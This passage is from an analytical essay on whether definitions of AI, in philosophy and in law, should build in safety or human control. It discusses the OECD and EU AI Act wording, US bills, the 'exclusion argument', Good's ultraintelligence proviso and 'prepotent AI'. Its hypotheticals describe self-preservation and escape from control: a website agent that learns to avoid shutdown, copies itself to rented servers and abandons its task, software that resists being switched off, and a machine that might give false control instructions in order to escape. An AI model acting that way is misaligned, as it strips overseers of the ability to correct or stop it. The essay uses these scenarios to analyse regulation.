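Some institutions have dropped the word "safety" from their names. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* notes that in 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The share of safety papers still continued to rise, though researchers may take more than a year or two to respond to a change of name.

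### Money, hardware and benchmarks

A rival explanation is that funding, equipment and benchmarks determine what researchers do, and definitions follow. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes this process as a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt goals with too little scientific or social merit. The goal lottery is one of six traps that, according to the paper, talk of AGI makes worse.

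The paper's examples support the rival explanation quite well. Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, had been out of favour for decades before it revived in the 2010s, partly because chips that do many calculations in parallel had become widely available. Researchers also compete for the top score on popular benchmarks because high scores help their careers, even when those scores are a poor guide to how a system performs in real use. The paper casts doubt even on benchmarks designed to encourage new approaches, since they tend to become another contest for the top score.

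Companies' influence on the papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample grew, with the share that had an author from a company rising from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. Companies have a good reason to care about performance however AI is defined. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describe a cycle in which even small improvements in performance are worth large sums, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvements. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a similar cycle within research, where an emphasis on performance measures influences what other researchers pursue next.

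Wang's own history of AI also fits the rival explanation, because in it results and reputation usually changed first and researchers adjusted their aims afterwards. The founders wanted machines comparable to the human mind, but several ambitious projects failed and people began to doubt that anyone could build such machines. To restore the field's reputation, most researchers turned to practical problems and single cognitive functions, and for a long time they treated talk of thinking machines as unserious. The success of deep learning then helped revive the old ambition.

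The two explanations are compatible, because institutions can attach money to a definition. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, reportedly included a profit test for AGI in a business agreement. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* says that OpenAI's economic definition helps guide its engineering decisions. A definition probably has the most influence when it determines who gets something from a funder, conference or contract. Adding safety to the definition in a grant's terms would therefore have much more effect than adding it to a dictionary's definition.

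The paper recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals, not that they define AGI better. If they need a single goal, it proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal resembles Russell's aim for the field, but the paper doesn't require a system to be beneficial to count as AI. The paper presents an argument and no experiment, so it doesn't measure how researchers would have behaved if nobody had used the term "AGI".

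### A textbook changes its definition

A better test would be a case where the definition changed but the incentives didn't. The closest example is the 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, whose new definition allows an AI system to be uncertain about human objectives. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 the same year, and most leading systems since then have been language models, which nobody built as assistance games.

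The most widely used AI textbook changed its definition, but the field's most important systems developed in another direction. This is only weak evidence against a strong version of Wang's claim, because the change to the book was small and students who read it in 2020 have had little time to become senior researchers. Companies were also discovering that larger language models worked better, which gave them a strong reason to keep building them whatever any textbook said.

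Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an idea related to Russell's, did spread widely. Developers use it to train a model to produce answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method in a 2017 paper, three years before the new edition. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes how it has since become part of ordinary machine learning. Companies adopted it without any change in the meaning of "AI", probably because it made chatbots much more useful.

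### Adding an adjective

People who want safer machines can also add an adjective to "AI" instead of redefining it. Yudkowsky wrote about "friendly AI" in the early 2000s, meaning machines with benevolent goals. An expert group advising the European Commission used "trustworthy AI" in 2019 for systems that are lawful, ethical and robust. In 2024, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that promised to build only safe superintelligence.

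Russell, Dewey and Tegmark chose "robust and beneficial". They described research on AI's benefits to society as a significant expansion of a field that had focused on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They also divided robustness into problems that engineers could work on:

- Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements?
- Validity: were those the right requirements?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
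- Control: can people correct it once it is running?

Dividing the problem this way is useful because "beneficial" is too vague to test. Russell and colleagues point out that engineers can prove that a system meets a requirement, but not that meeting it will be good for people, unless somebody first defines "good" formally.

After a conference in 2015, more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting these priorities. In 2019, only 9 of the 2,701 papers at the three machine-learning conferences were about safety. The letter's priorities also included economics and law, which those conferences rarely cover, so the count doesn't fully measure the letter's effect. Still, it suggests that a widely supported change in the field's stated aims can have little early effect on what researchers publish.

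If we describe safety with an adjective instead of including it in the definition of AI, we can warn people about unfriendly AI or unsafe superintelligence without having to explain that it isn't really AI. One group may also ask for AI that people can control and another for AI that is fair, without first arguing over the word "AI".

The disadvantage is that an adjective such as "safe" can make safety look optional. A company may use the adjective to name a separate team, and engineers elsewhere in the company may decide that safety is that team's job. Russell wants to change this attitude, which he rightly says would be odd in civil engineering.

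Research labeled with an extra adjective can still become mainstream, though. Wang explains that researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines adopted terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" because "AI" no longer meant what it once had. Stone thought the separate name was unnecessary, since "AI" could cover both narrow and general work. But "AGI" has since become the declared goal of several of the world's richest companies, and few people now regard it as a specialty that other researchers can ignore.

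In 2025, Microsoft began to use "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that remains in the service of people. The word "humanist" doesn't specify whether people must be able to shut the AI down, so the term alone might describe a system that serves people by running a country's hospitals superbly but resists being switched off. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that excludes such a system. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It also requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it wasn't evidence of how the company's models would behave, but it gave outsiders definite requirements to check.

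### Persuasive definitions

The philosopher Charles Stevenson explained in a 1938 paper why people argue over words like these. He described persuasive definitions, which people use to change what others care about by giving a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping most of its emotional force. In his example, a community admires "culture", by which it means being widely read and knowing the arts. Someone who values imagination more then says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. If the others accept this, they shift some of their admiration from well-read people to imaginative ones, although nobody has given them a reason to admire imagination.

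"Real AI serves human objectives" could work in the same way. The word "AI" attracts students, investors and government grants, and the new definition would direct that enthusiasm towards machines that serve people. A persuasive definition isn't necessarily dishonest, and this one might do some good. But a company could draw on the same enthusiasm by announcing that real AI acts without waiting for permission.

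A new definition of AI would succeed only if researchers changed their work as well as how they describe it. A laboratory seeking a grant for "AI" in the new sense could describe its existing work as serving human objectives and carry on as before. To detect this, the funder would need a test of safety, and would then be relying on that test more than on the definition.

### Engineering the concept of AI safety

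Conceptual engineering is a more open way to change a meaning. Conceptual engineers say what they want a concept to do and argue that a revised version would do it better, so critics can dispute both the purpose and the revision. The philosopher Herman Cappelen describes the practice as "assessing and improving our representational devices", which include concepts. It covers Carnap's explication, but some conceptual engineers also have moral or political purposes.

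In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply the method to the term "AI safety". They observe that many researchers would describe AI safety as work to reduce harm from AI, but often treat it more narrowly in practice. Some reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and others regard the field as a branch of safety engineering. Research on bias, privacy or misinformation then seems marginal, even though it also aims to reduce harm.

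Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the boundaries of AI safety research matter because they influence what researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get funding and which experts governments consult. They want the concept of AI safety to explain what existing safety research has in common and to help reduce harm. They argue that a broad definition, which counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research, serves both purposes best. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to separate fields.

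They support the second purpose by comparing imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects and experts purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The others do the same but consider only catastrophic risks, or only engineering methods. The first community should prevent more harm because it can choose any project the others can, and many more.

This comparison is less convincing than it looks because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first community's members choose projects well, which is why that community does better. A real community with a broad definition might choose badly, perhaps by favouring the projects that are easiest to publish or most popular with politicians. A community with a narrow definition might have funding that nobody would have given it for a broader purpose. Whether a new definition improves people's choices is an empirical question,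 as it is for Russell's proposal.

Other people expect the broad definition to do harm. In Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Yudkowsky says that preventing human extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Others in the industry worried that the field would become politically controversial if "safety" covered diversity in generated images. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replies that researchers and technology companies had used the term broadly from the start, and that a British government institute was trying to narrow it. Both sides assume that the label will affect money and attention, which is some evidence that it does, though it may show only that they believe so.

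The same method gives a less favourable result for a normative definition of "AI". A safety requirement would not help explain what chess programs, spam filters and language models have in common. It might reduce harm if funders and employers enforced it, but they could do that without redefining "AI". Harding and Kirk-Giannini keep "AI" neutral. Their definition of AI safety refers to harms from AI systems, and researchers would have far fewer such harms to study if harmful systems didn't count as AI.

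### What a seller could imply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn of "safety-washing". If AI safety meant only preventing future catastrophes, a company could talk often about safety while resisting rules on the harm its products do now. A normative definition of "AI" would create a similar opportunity, because calling a product "AI" would already imply that it was safe.

Suppose experts agreed that only controllable machines are AI, and newspapers reported this. A firm sells hospitals an "AI nurse" that sometimes ignores the stop button. Its salespeople use "AI" in the old sense of clever software, but a hospital manager who has read about the new definition takes it to mean that hospital staff can stop the machine. The firm could profit from the misunderstanding without making any claim about control. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that developers already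 benefit from the positive associations of "intelligence" while defining it in ways that suit them. The new definition would give them another favourable association to use.

This risk would shrink if most people learned the new meaning and somebody punished sellers who misused it. But that could take many years, and until then buyers could confuse the word's two meanings. If the firm had to write "controllable AI nurse", the manager would know that the firm was making a claim about control and could ask for the test results.

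## Why legal definitions usually keep safety out

A hospital manager who is unsure what a seller means by "AI" can ask, but a government inspector must use the definition in the law she enforces, and she usually has no power over machines that don't meet it.

Legislators regulate a technology in two steps. A scope definition determines which things the law covers, and duties specify what the people responsible for those things must do. A law on lifts might define a lift as a powered platform that carries people between floors, and require owners to test the cable every year. A lift with a frayed cable still meets that definition, so the law still applies to its owner.

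Legislators can act solely for the sake of safety and still leave it out of the definition. In the World Economic Forum's *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, the legal researcher Gary Lea argued that regulators care about what AI scientists produce and any risks those products pose to the public. For the definition, he used Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, because it points to abilities a regulator could measure. He expected that regulators would have to split intelligence into separate abilities, such as movement and communication, before they could certify anything, but he did not propose safety as one of those abilities.

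### A one-line statute

Suppose a law requires the operator of an AI system to have it inspected every year. It defines an AI system as software that learns from data and that its operator can switch off at any time.

Suppose a bus company plans its timetables with learning software that stops whenever a dispatcher tells it to, while a power company runs its turbines with learning software that has learned to keep running when operators try to switch it off. If the law defines AI as learning software that people can control, only the timetable software meets the definition, so the bus company has to pay for an inspection every year and the power company doesn't.

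This is the exclusion argument against normative definitions in law. If a law covers only safe or controllable systems, the dangerous ones escape it. The parliament can fix this by moving the safety conditions from the definition to the operator's duties. It could define an AI system as software that learns from data, then require the operator to be able to switch it off and to have it inspected. The law would then cover both companies, and the power company would be breaking it.

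The original statute also gives companies a financial reason to disable the switch. The law covers a power station's software only if the switch works, so if inspections cost €50,000 a year and disabling the switch costs €500, a company that cares only about money will disable it. The inspector may enter the power station only if the law covers its software, so she would have to know that the switch works before she could go in to check it.

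If the legal definition required AI to be safe or controllable, a system that became unsafe or uncontrollable would also fall outside the law. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a 2026 bill in the US Congress, would require developers to report models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If "AI" meant only controllable machines, a developer could argue that such a model wasn't AI and didn't have to be reported. The bill avoids this problem by having the Department of Commerce choose which models to cover based on their capabilities.

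A defender of normative definitions can reply that laws also grant benefits. If the parliament offered a tax credit for using AI systems, its original definition would deny the credit to the power company, which seems right. The exclusion argument applies to laws that burden whatever they cover, and it reverses for laws that grant money or permission. But laws about dangerous technology mostly impose burdens, and even a law that grants permission tends to need a neutral term. "Only AI systems may run power stations" would ban human operators, so the parliament would have to write that no *learning software* may run a power station unless it is an AI system. The law would then use "learning software" the way laws now use a capability-based definition of AI.

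President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models", large models that perform well at tasks posing serious risks, such as helping people to make biological weapons. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), covered these models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". Without this wording, a developer might have argued that its model fell outside the definition because it refused dangerous requests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

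### "Human-defined objectives"

A mild form of the same flaw appears in one of the most widely copied legal definitions of AI. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023, its members replaced that phrase with "for explicit or implicit objectives". They also added "content" to the list of outputs, to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images.

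The OECD explained that an objective can be implicit when a system follows rules whose purpose it doesn't represent, or when it is "capable of learning new objectives". An explanatory memorandum from the OECD (2024) gives more detail. As excerpted in the OECD's *What is AI?*, it describes four kinds of objective, which may overlap:

- Explicit: a developer writes the objective into the system, as in a program that plays a game to win.
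- Implicit in rules: a driving system has a rule to stop at red lights, but nothing in it states the aim of avoiding accidents.
- Implicit in training data: a language model learns to imitate people, and its engineers may not know which objectives the data contain.
- Not fully known in advance: a system gradually learns what its user wants, as in Russell's assistance games.

Suppose a company gives a software agent the objective of keeping its website running. Engineers often shut the agent down for repairs during training, and it acquires a second goal of avoiding shutdown, which nobody gave it. The agent probably still counts as AI under the 2019 wording, because it can make decisions for an objective that people defined, and the wording doesn't require all of its objectives to come from people.

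Suppose the agent copies itself onto rented servers, abandons the website and works only to keep itself running. Arguably, it still *can* pursue a human-defined objective, even though it no longer does. But the company's lawyer might argue that the agent no longer makes any decisions for human-defined objectives, so it isn't an AI system and the company has no duties concerning it. A court would probably reject this argument, but the 2019 wording makes it possible. The revised wording makes the argument much harder to defend, because learning a new objective is one of the OECD's own examples.

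The memorandum also says that people can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started its development. On that view, even the runaway agent's goal may be human-defined. This reading of "human-defined" is too broad, since parents start a child's development without defining the child's ambitions.

The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell finds the revised wording worse than the old in her entry for *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions from the Aspen Institute. She asks what an implicit objective is, and objects that the revision removes any mention of the people who build AI and makes it seem to exist apart from them. She is right that "implicit" is unclear, but the definition doesn't need to mention the people responsible, because a law can name them in its duties, for example by requiring something of a "developer".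 The OECD says it deliberately left liability out of the definition.

U.S. federal law still uses the older wording. Congress copied it into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and it now appears in section 9401 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. A more recent copy published by Counsel Stack Legal Research has the same words. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI and a federal statute on research and innovation both adopt the definition by reference.

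Recent bills haven't changed this. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would edit the paragraph that contains "human-defined objectives", but only to add the abbreviation "AI" and some related definitions. The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026), which legislators sent to the state's governor, only defines AI, and it also uses the older wording. Nathan Walker, another contributor to the Aspen handbook, argues that the federal phrase doesn't account for agents that increasingly set their own aims. He proposes "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", though lawyers could then dispute whether the runaway agent's goal was indirectly human-defined.

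The gap does little harm in the 2020 act, which mainly coordinates research and doesn't regulate dangerous machines. It would matter more if Congress borrowed the definition for a safety law. This could easily happen, since Cavello and colleagues found that drafters often reuse definitions wholesale, even for laws with very different goals. A federal agency might not be able to fix the gap afterwards, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

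### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act follows the OECD's revised wording closely. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 divide the Act's definition into seven elements. An AI system:

1. is machine-based;
2. operates with some level of autonomy;
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has explicit or implicit objectives;
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
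6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can influence physical or virtual environments.

The preamble to the Act adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The runaway website agent therefore fits the definition, even though its developers intended it for something else.

None of the seven elements requires safety. One of them, autonomy, even requires some independence from human involvement, according to the preamble. The guidelines exclude systems designed to work only with full manual involvement, so a machine that needs a person's hand for every movement is very controllable but isn't AI under the Act. An AI system can still be controllable, since it can work on its own for hours and have an off switch.

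The Act deals with risk in the rules that follow its definition of AI. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to choose staff, and lighter transparency duties on some others. The Commission expects most AI systems to have no duties under the Act. General-purpose models have separate rules, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks.

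One duty for high-risk systems is very close to controllability. Once it applies, providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. Because this is a duty and not part of the definition of AI, a recruitment system that nobody can interrupt will still be a high-risk AI system, and its provider will be breaking the law.

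American legislators have proposed laws with the same structure. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down the systems it covers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month, would set duties according to what a system can do. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies that train the most capable models would have to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, while companies that only use other firms' tools would have the lightest duties.

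### Drafting rules and drug law

The *Joint Practical Guide*, which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission use when they write laws, says that definitions must not contain autonomous normative provisions, such as duties. People look for their obligations in the main articles of a law and may miss one in a list of definitions.

The rule supports capability-based definitions less than it may seem to. "An AI system is learning software, *which must have an off switch*" breaks the rule because it puts a duty in a definition. "An AI system is learning software *that has an off switch*" doesn't clearly break it, because it imposes no duty and only narrows what the law covers. Showing why that narrower scope is a mistake still requires the exclusion argument. The guide also isn't legally binding.

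US drug law separates scope from duties in a similar way. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a drug partly as an article intended for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease. A poisonous pill sold as a cancer cure is therefore a drug. Another section forbids companies to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it on evidence that it is safe and effective.

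In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, in which the drug was dissolved in a poisonous chemical, and more than 100 people died. The law at the time covered the medicine but didn't require anyone to test whether it was safe. The FDA could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", officials would have had no legal ground for seizing it. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. It also widened the definition of "drug", without limiting it to safe products.

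American drug law includes safety in its definition of a "new drug", which is, roughly, a drug that qualified experts do *not* generally recognise as safe and effective for its labelled use. Doubt about a product's safety therefore brings it under the stricter rules, and a company can avoid them only by showing that experts already accept the product. A normative definition of AI would have the opposite effect, because doubt about a machine's safety would help its maker avoid the rules. The exclusion argument therefore does not apply to every definition that mentions safety.

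The parallel also shows that a neutral definition can have gaps. Because the definition of a drug depends on intended use, sellers of herbal supplements can often avoid drug law by not claiming to treat a disease. A software company might similarly try to avoid an AI law by calling its product "automation". But an inspector could check whether the product learns from data without first deciding whether it was safe.

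### One hundred legal texts

Paul Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Wayne Law Review* in 2025, is the broadest survey of what legal definitions of AI contain. It covers 100 laws, regulations, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, including 15 from the United States and 18 that are international. Weitzel found them through news reports, tracking services, law firms, think tanks and searches by country, and kept only texts that governments or other bodies had adopted. He labelled every word of each definition by hand and grouped the words by theme, putting "learning" with "adapting", for example.

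Thirty-two of the hundred texts don't define AI at all. These include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. The elements that Weitzel counted in the others were:

| Element of the definition | Texts | Share of the 68 texts that define AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 | 79% |
| What AI is made of, such as a machine | 48 | 71% |
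| A "system" | 48 | 71% |
| Learning or adapting | 46 | 68% |
| Generating output | 42 | 62% |
| Mimicking people | 36 | 53% |
| Objectives or goals | 33 | 49% |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 | 46% |
| A specific architecture | 17 | 25% |

Neither safety nor human control is among these elements. This is good evidence that such requirements are uncommon, because Weitzel labelled whole definitions instead of searching for words he expected. It is weaker evidence that no definition contains one, because his collection is incomplete, nobody else checked his labels, and he might have put a rare requirement in another category.

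The most common element of legal definitions of AI includes autonomy, which is closer to freedom from human control than to controllability. The first US statute to define AI, a 2018 defence act, covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". If this were the only way to qualify, an operator could take a system out of the law's scope by appointing a supervisor, even one who did very little. Mark Dalton, who discusses the act in the Aspen handbook, asks how much oversight would be "significant". This question matters less because a system can qualify in several other ways, such as by learning from data, so a closely supervised neural network is still AI under the act.

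Weitzel found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator. He says some definitions would even cover a sundial, because people design and build sundials on scientific principles. Requiring safety would not fix this, because a calculator is safe and its owner can switch it off. The definitions would still cover the calculator but would no longer cover the power company's software.

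A legal definition of AI that includes calculators does little harm if the law's duties apply only to risky uses. As Rumman Chowdhury explains in the Aspen handbook, Colorado's 2024 AI Act defines AI broadly but applies its main duties to systems that influence important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The act exempts calculators and spell-checkers unless they make such decisions. Leaving out a system that should be covered is harder to correct, since officials may have no power to examine it.

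Weitzel also found that no text in his collection defines where a "system" ends. Suppose an app that hires outdoor workers relies on a weather app to estimate how many people to hire. If the two form one system, the makers of the weather app could be subject to the rules for high-risk recruitment software. Adding controllability to the definition would make this problem worse. Under the original one-line statute, the power company could count an engineer who can cut the fuel supply as part of its "system" if it wanted the system to be classed as controllable, and count only the software if it didn't.

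### "Safe and controllable" AI in China

Chinese policy comes closest to joining AI and control in a single phrase. In 2019, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for governing AI, one of which is that AI should be "safe and controllable". In 2021, the same committee published ethical norms under which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and AI should always remain under human control.

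These texts describe how AI should be, so they don't make control part of its definition. Weitzel notes that China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework doesn't define AI at all. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services do define generative AI technology, but by capability, as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video.

The Chinese phrase for "secure and controllable" is ambiguous because *anquan* means both safety and security. In rules about buying technology, the phrase has often concerned China's dependence on foreign suppliers. A chip could be controllable in that sense because a Chinese company makes it, even if nobody could stop the software running on it.

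### Who gains from a broad definition

Leaving safety out of a definition doesn't make it politically neutral. Companies usually want their products to be covered by a law that provides money, but not by one that imposes duties. Dalton explains that the broad definition in the 2018 defence act helped justify large budgets for military AI and encouraged "AI washing", in which sellers describe ordinary software as AI to get funding. An equally broad definition in a safety law would give those sellers a reason to deny that their software was AI.

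The European definition of AI changed considerably while legislators negotiated the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed techniques, and software that used statistical methods or search could qualify. The final Act dropped the list and based the definition on inference, which excluded a larger share of ordinary software. Legislators may have narrowed the definition for practical reasons rather than as a concession to industry, since inspectors would waste time if the law treated every spreadsheet as AI. But each change to the wording affected which companies would have to prepare for the new rules.

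Russell recalled efforts during the negotiations to define general-purpose systems as not AI at all, and attempts to remove the Act's whole section on foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. Either change would have spared the developers of the most capable systems, the first by narrowing the Act's scope and the second by removing duties. Russell didn't say who was behind these attempts, and he was arguing for stricter rules at the time. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, so both attempts failed.

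A normative definition would make such lobbying much easier. A company could argue, with some support from safety researchers, that nobody knows how to control general-purpose systems reliably, and that they therefore aren't AI. Its best legal defence would be the same evidence that should worry a regulator, and it wouldn't have to persuade legislators to exclude these systems by name.

Some companies prefer a definition that many countries share, however broad it is. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, has recommended the OECD's definition. A company that sells the same product in thirty countries saves money if it has to check it against only one definition. Weitzel argues that vagueness also causes problems, and reports that some companies delayed AI products in Europe and blamed legal uncertainty. He acknowledges that companies may have said this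 partly to get weaker rules.

### Regulating without defining AI

In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that a good legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable and practicable. He finds that existing definitions of AI don't meet the most important of these requirements. To avoid the dispute over the word, he proposes that legislators decide which risks they want to reduce and define the main sources of those risks. A source could be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the world.

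Schuett's approach uses risk to decide what a law covers, without requiring the covered systems to be safe. In the power company's case, legislators could regulate any software that runs a power station without deciding whether it is intelligent. An inspector could tell whether the law applied by checking where the software was installed. The approach also works well as technology changes. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019, covers automated decision systems however they are built, and Cavello and colleagues point out that its definition needed no update after ChatGPT appeared.

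New Zealand's 2020 charter on government algorithms has no technical definition, Weitzel reports. It instead calls for the agencies that sign it to focus on algorithms with a high risk of unintended consequences or a serious effect if they go wrong. This gives agencies flexibility, but each must judge how risky an algorithm is before knowing how much attention the charter requires. That may work for agencies that signed voluntarily, but a company that wanted to avoid an inspection would have good reason to judge its own software harmless.

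Schuett's more specific categories reduce this problem but leave some difficulties of definition. A robot vacuum cleaner and an autonomous weapon both interact with the physical world, so legislators would have to narrow that category. General-purpose models are even harder to categorize because they have no single use. Companies would also lobby over the list of risks instead of the meaning of "AI", and a system that was dangerous in an unlisted way would remain outside the law until legislators added that risk.

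## Definitions that build in danger

Some researchers and legislators go further than Schuett and use a term that applies only to machines that threaten people or escape human control. Such a term seems to avoid the exclusion argument because it covers dangerous systems. Whether it covers them in practice depends largely on who has to show that a machine is dangerous, and when.

### Good's proviso

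The mathematician I. J. Good (1966) gave an early definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His definition does not mention danger. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

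Good mentions control only in the proviso, so his definition covers both docile and uncontrollable machines. The proviso would have been redundant if he had defined ultraintelligent machines as docile, and impossible to meet if he had defined them as uncontrollable.

Good also left the machines' goals out of their definition. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that such an explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". He offered this as advice on building the machines, and it is close to what Russell proposed sixty years later.

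A condition stated outside a definition is easily left out. A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote Good's famous sentence often omit its proviso, that the machine must tell us how to control it. The proviso is also weaker than it looks, because a machine that wanted to escape could give false instructions.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made loss of control part of the definition. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

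- At least as impactful as humanity: the effects would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- Unstoppable to humanity: no group of people living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed that they should.

The first condition alone roughly describes what the funder Open Philanthropy calls "transformative AI". Prepotent AI is therefore transformative AI that people cannot stop.

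Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence, because a machine doesn't have to outthink people in every field to take control of the Earth from them. A virus can destroy a much more intelligent organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Similarly, a machine could become prepotent by copying itself and consuming resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. It could also do so by outperforming the world's scientists and engineers, or by persuading nations to give up control of their resources. The "system" may be a collection of programs with different makers, so no single program has to be unstoppable.

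People might still be able to steer a prepotent system that they could not halt, because Critch and Krueger don't count changing the form of the transformation as stopping it. A machine that runs a country's hospitals and resists being switched off is uncontrollable but not prepotent, because it has changed the world much less than farming did.

Prepotence doesn't imply disaster either. Critch and Krueger use a separate term, "misaligned prepotent AI", for systems that would make it impossible for humanity to survive. They expect that an arbitrary prepotent system would do this, because people need a narrow range of temperatures, a breathable atmosphere and complex food, and most large changes to the planet would take away at least one of these. But they allow that sufficiently careful researchers might preserve these conditions. They can discuss how much care would be enough because their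 definition of prepotence doesn't settle whether humanity would survive.

The concept of prepotence is more useful for research than for law. Whether a system is prepotent depends on what would happen if somebody deployed it, and the most convincing evidence would be a transformation that no regulator could then reverse. Critch and Krueger list unrecognised prepotence among the ways a catastrophe could begin, and they note that a system could become prepotent after its release. Prepotence also depends on human defences. A program that copies itself across the internet might be unstoppable one year but easy to stop the next, after engineers had fixed the flaws it used.

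### Superintelligence in two American bills

American legislators have tried to define superintelligence in law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of three traits, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

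1. It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed people at most mental tasks.
3. It can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which would pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The definition therefore requires that a machine could plausibly escape human control, even if it never has. A developer could not avoid the definition just by showing that its machine had behaved well so far. A machine that outperformed people at everything but could not modify itself would fall outside the definition, however dangerous it was.

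This gap would do little harm, because the bill's duties don't depend on the definition of superintelligence. They apply to developers of "advanced" AI systems, meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, which a company can count without deciding whether it has lost control of a system. These developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would study superintelligence, among other subjects, and officials would draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

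The bill's definition of "AI" is more of a problem. Hawley and Blumenthal copied the 2020 wording about "human-defined objectives" into a safety bill, where the gap in that wording matters most. The programme would test for loss of control, which the bill defines to include a system pursuing goals its designers didn't intend. Officials might therefore have to look for systems that the bill's definition of AI arguably excludes.

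Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Their later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Under the first wording, anyone who agreed with Chen and colleagues that AI already matches human intelligence could have concluded that the law would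 ban existing systems at once.

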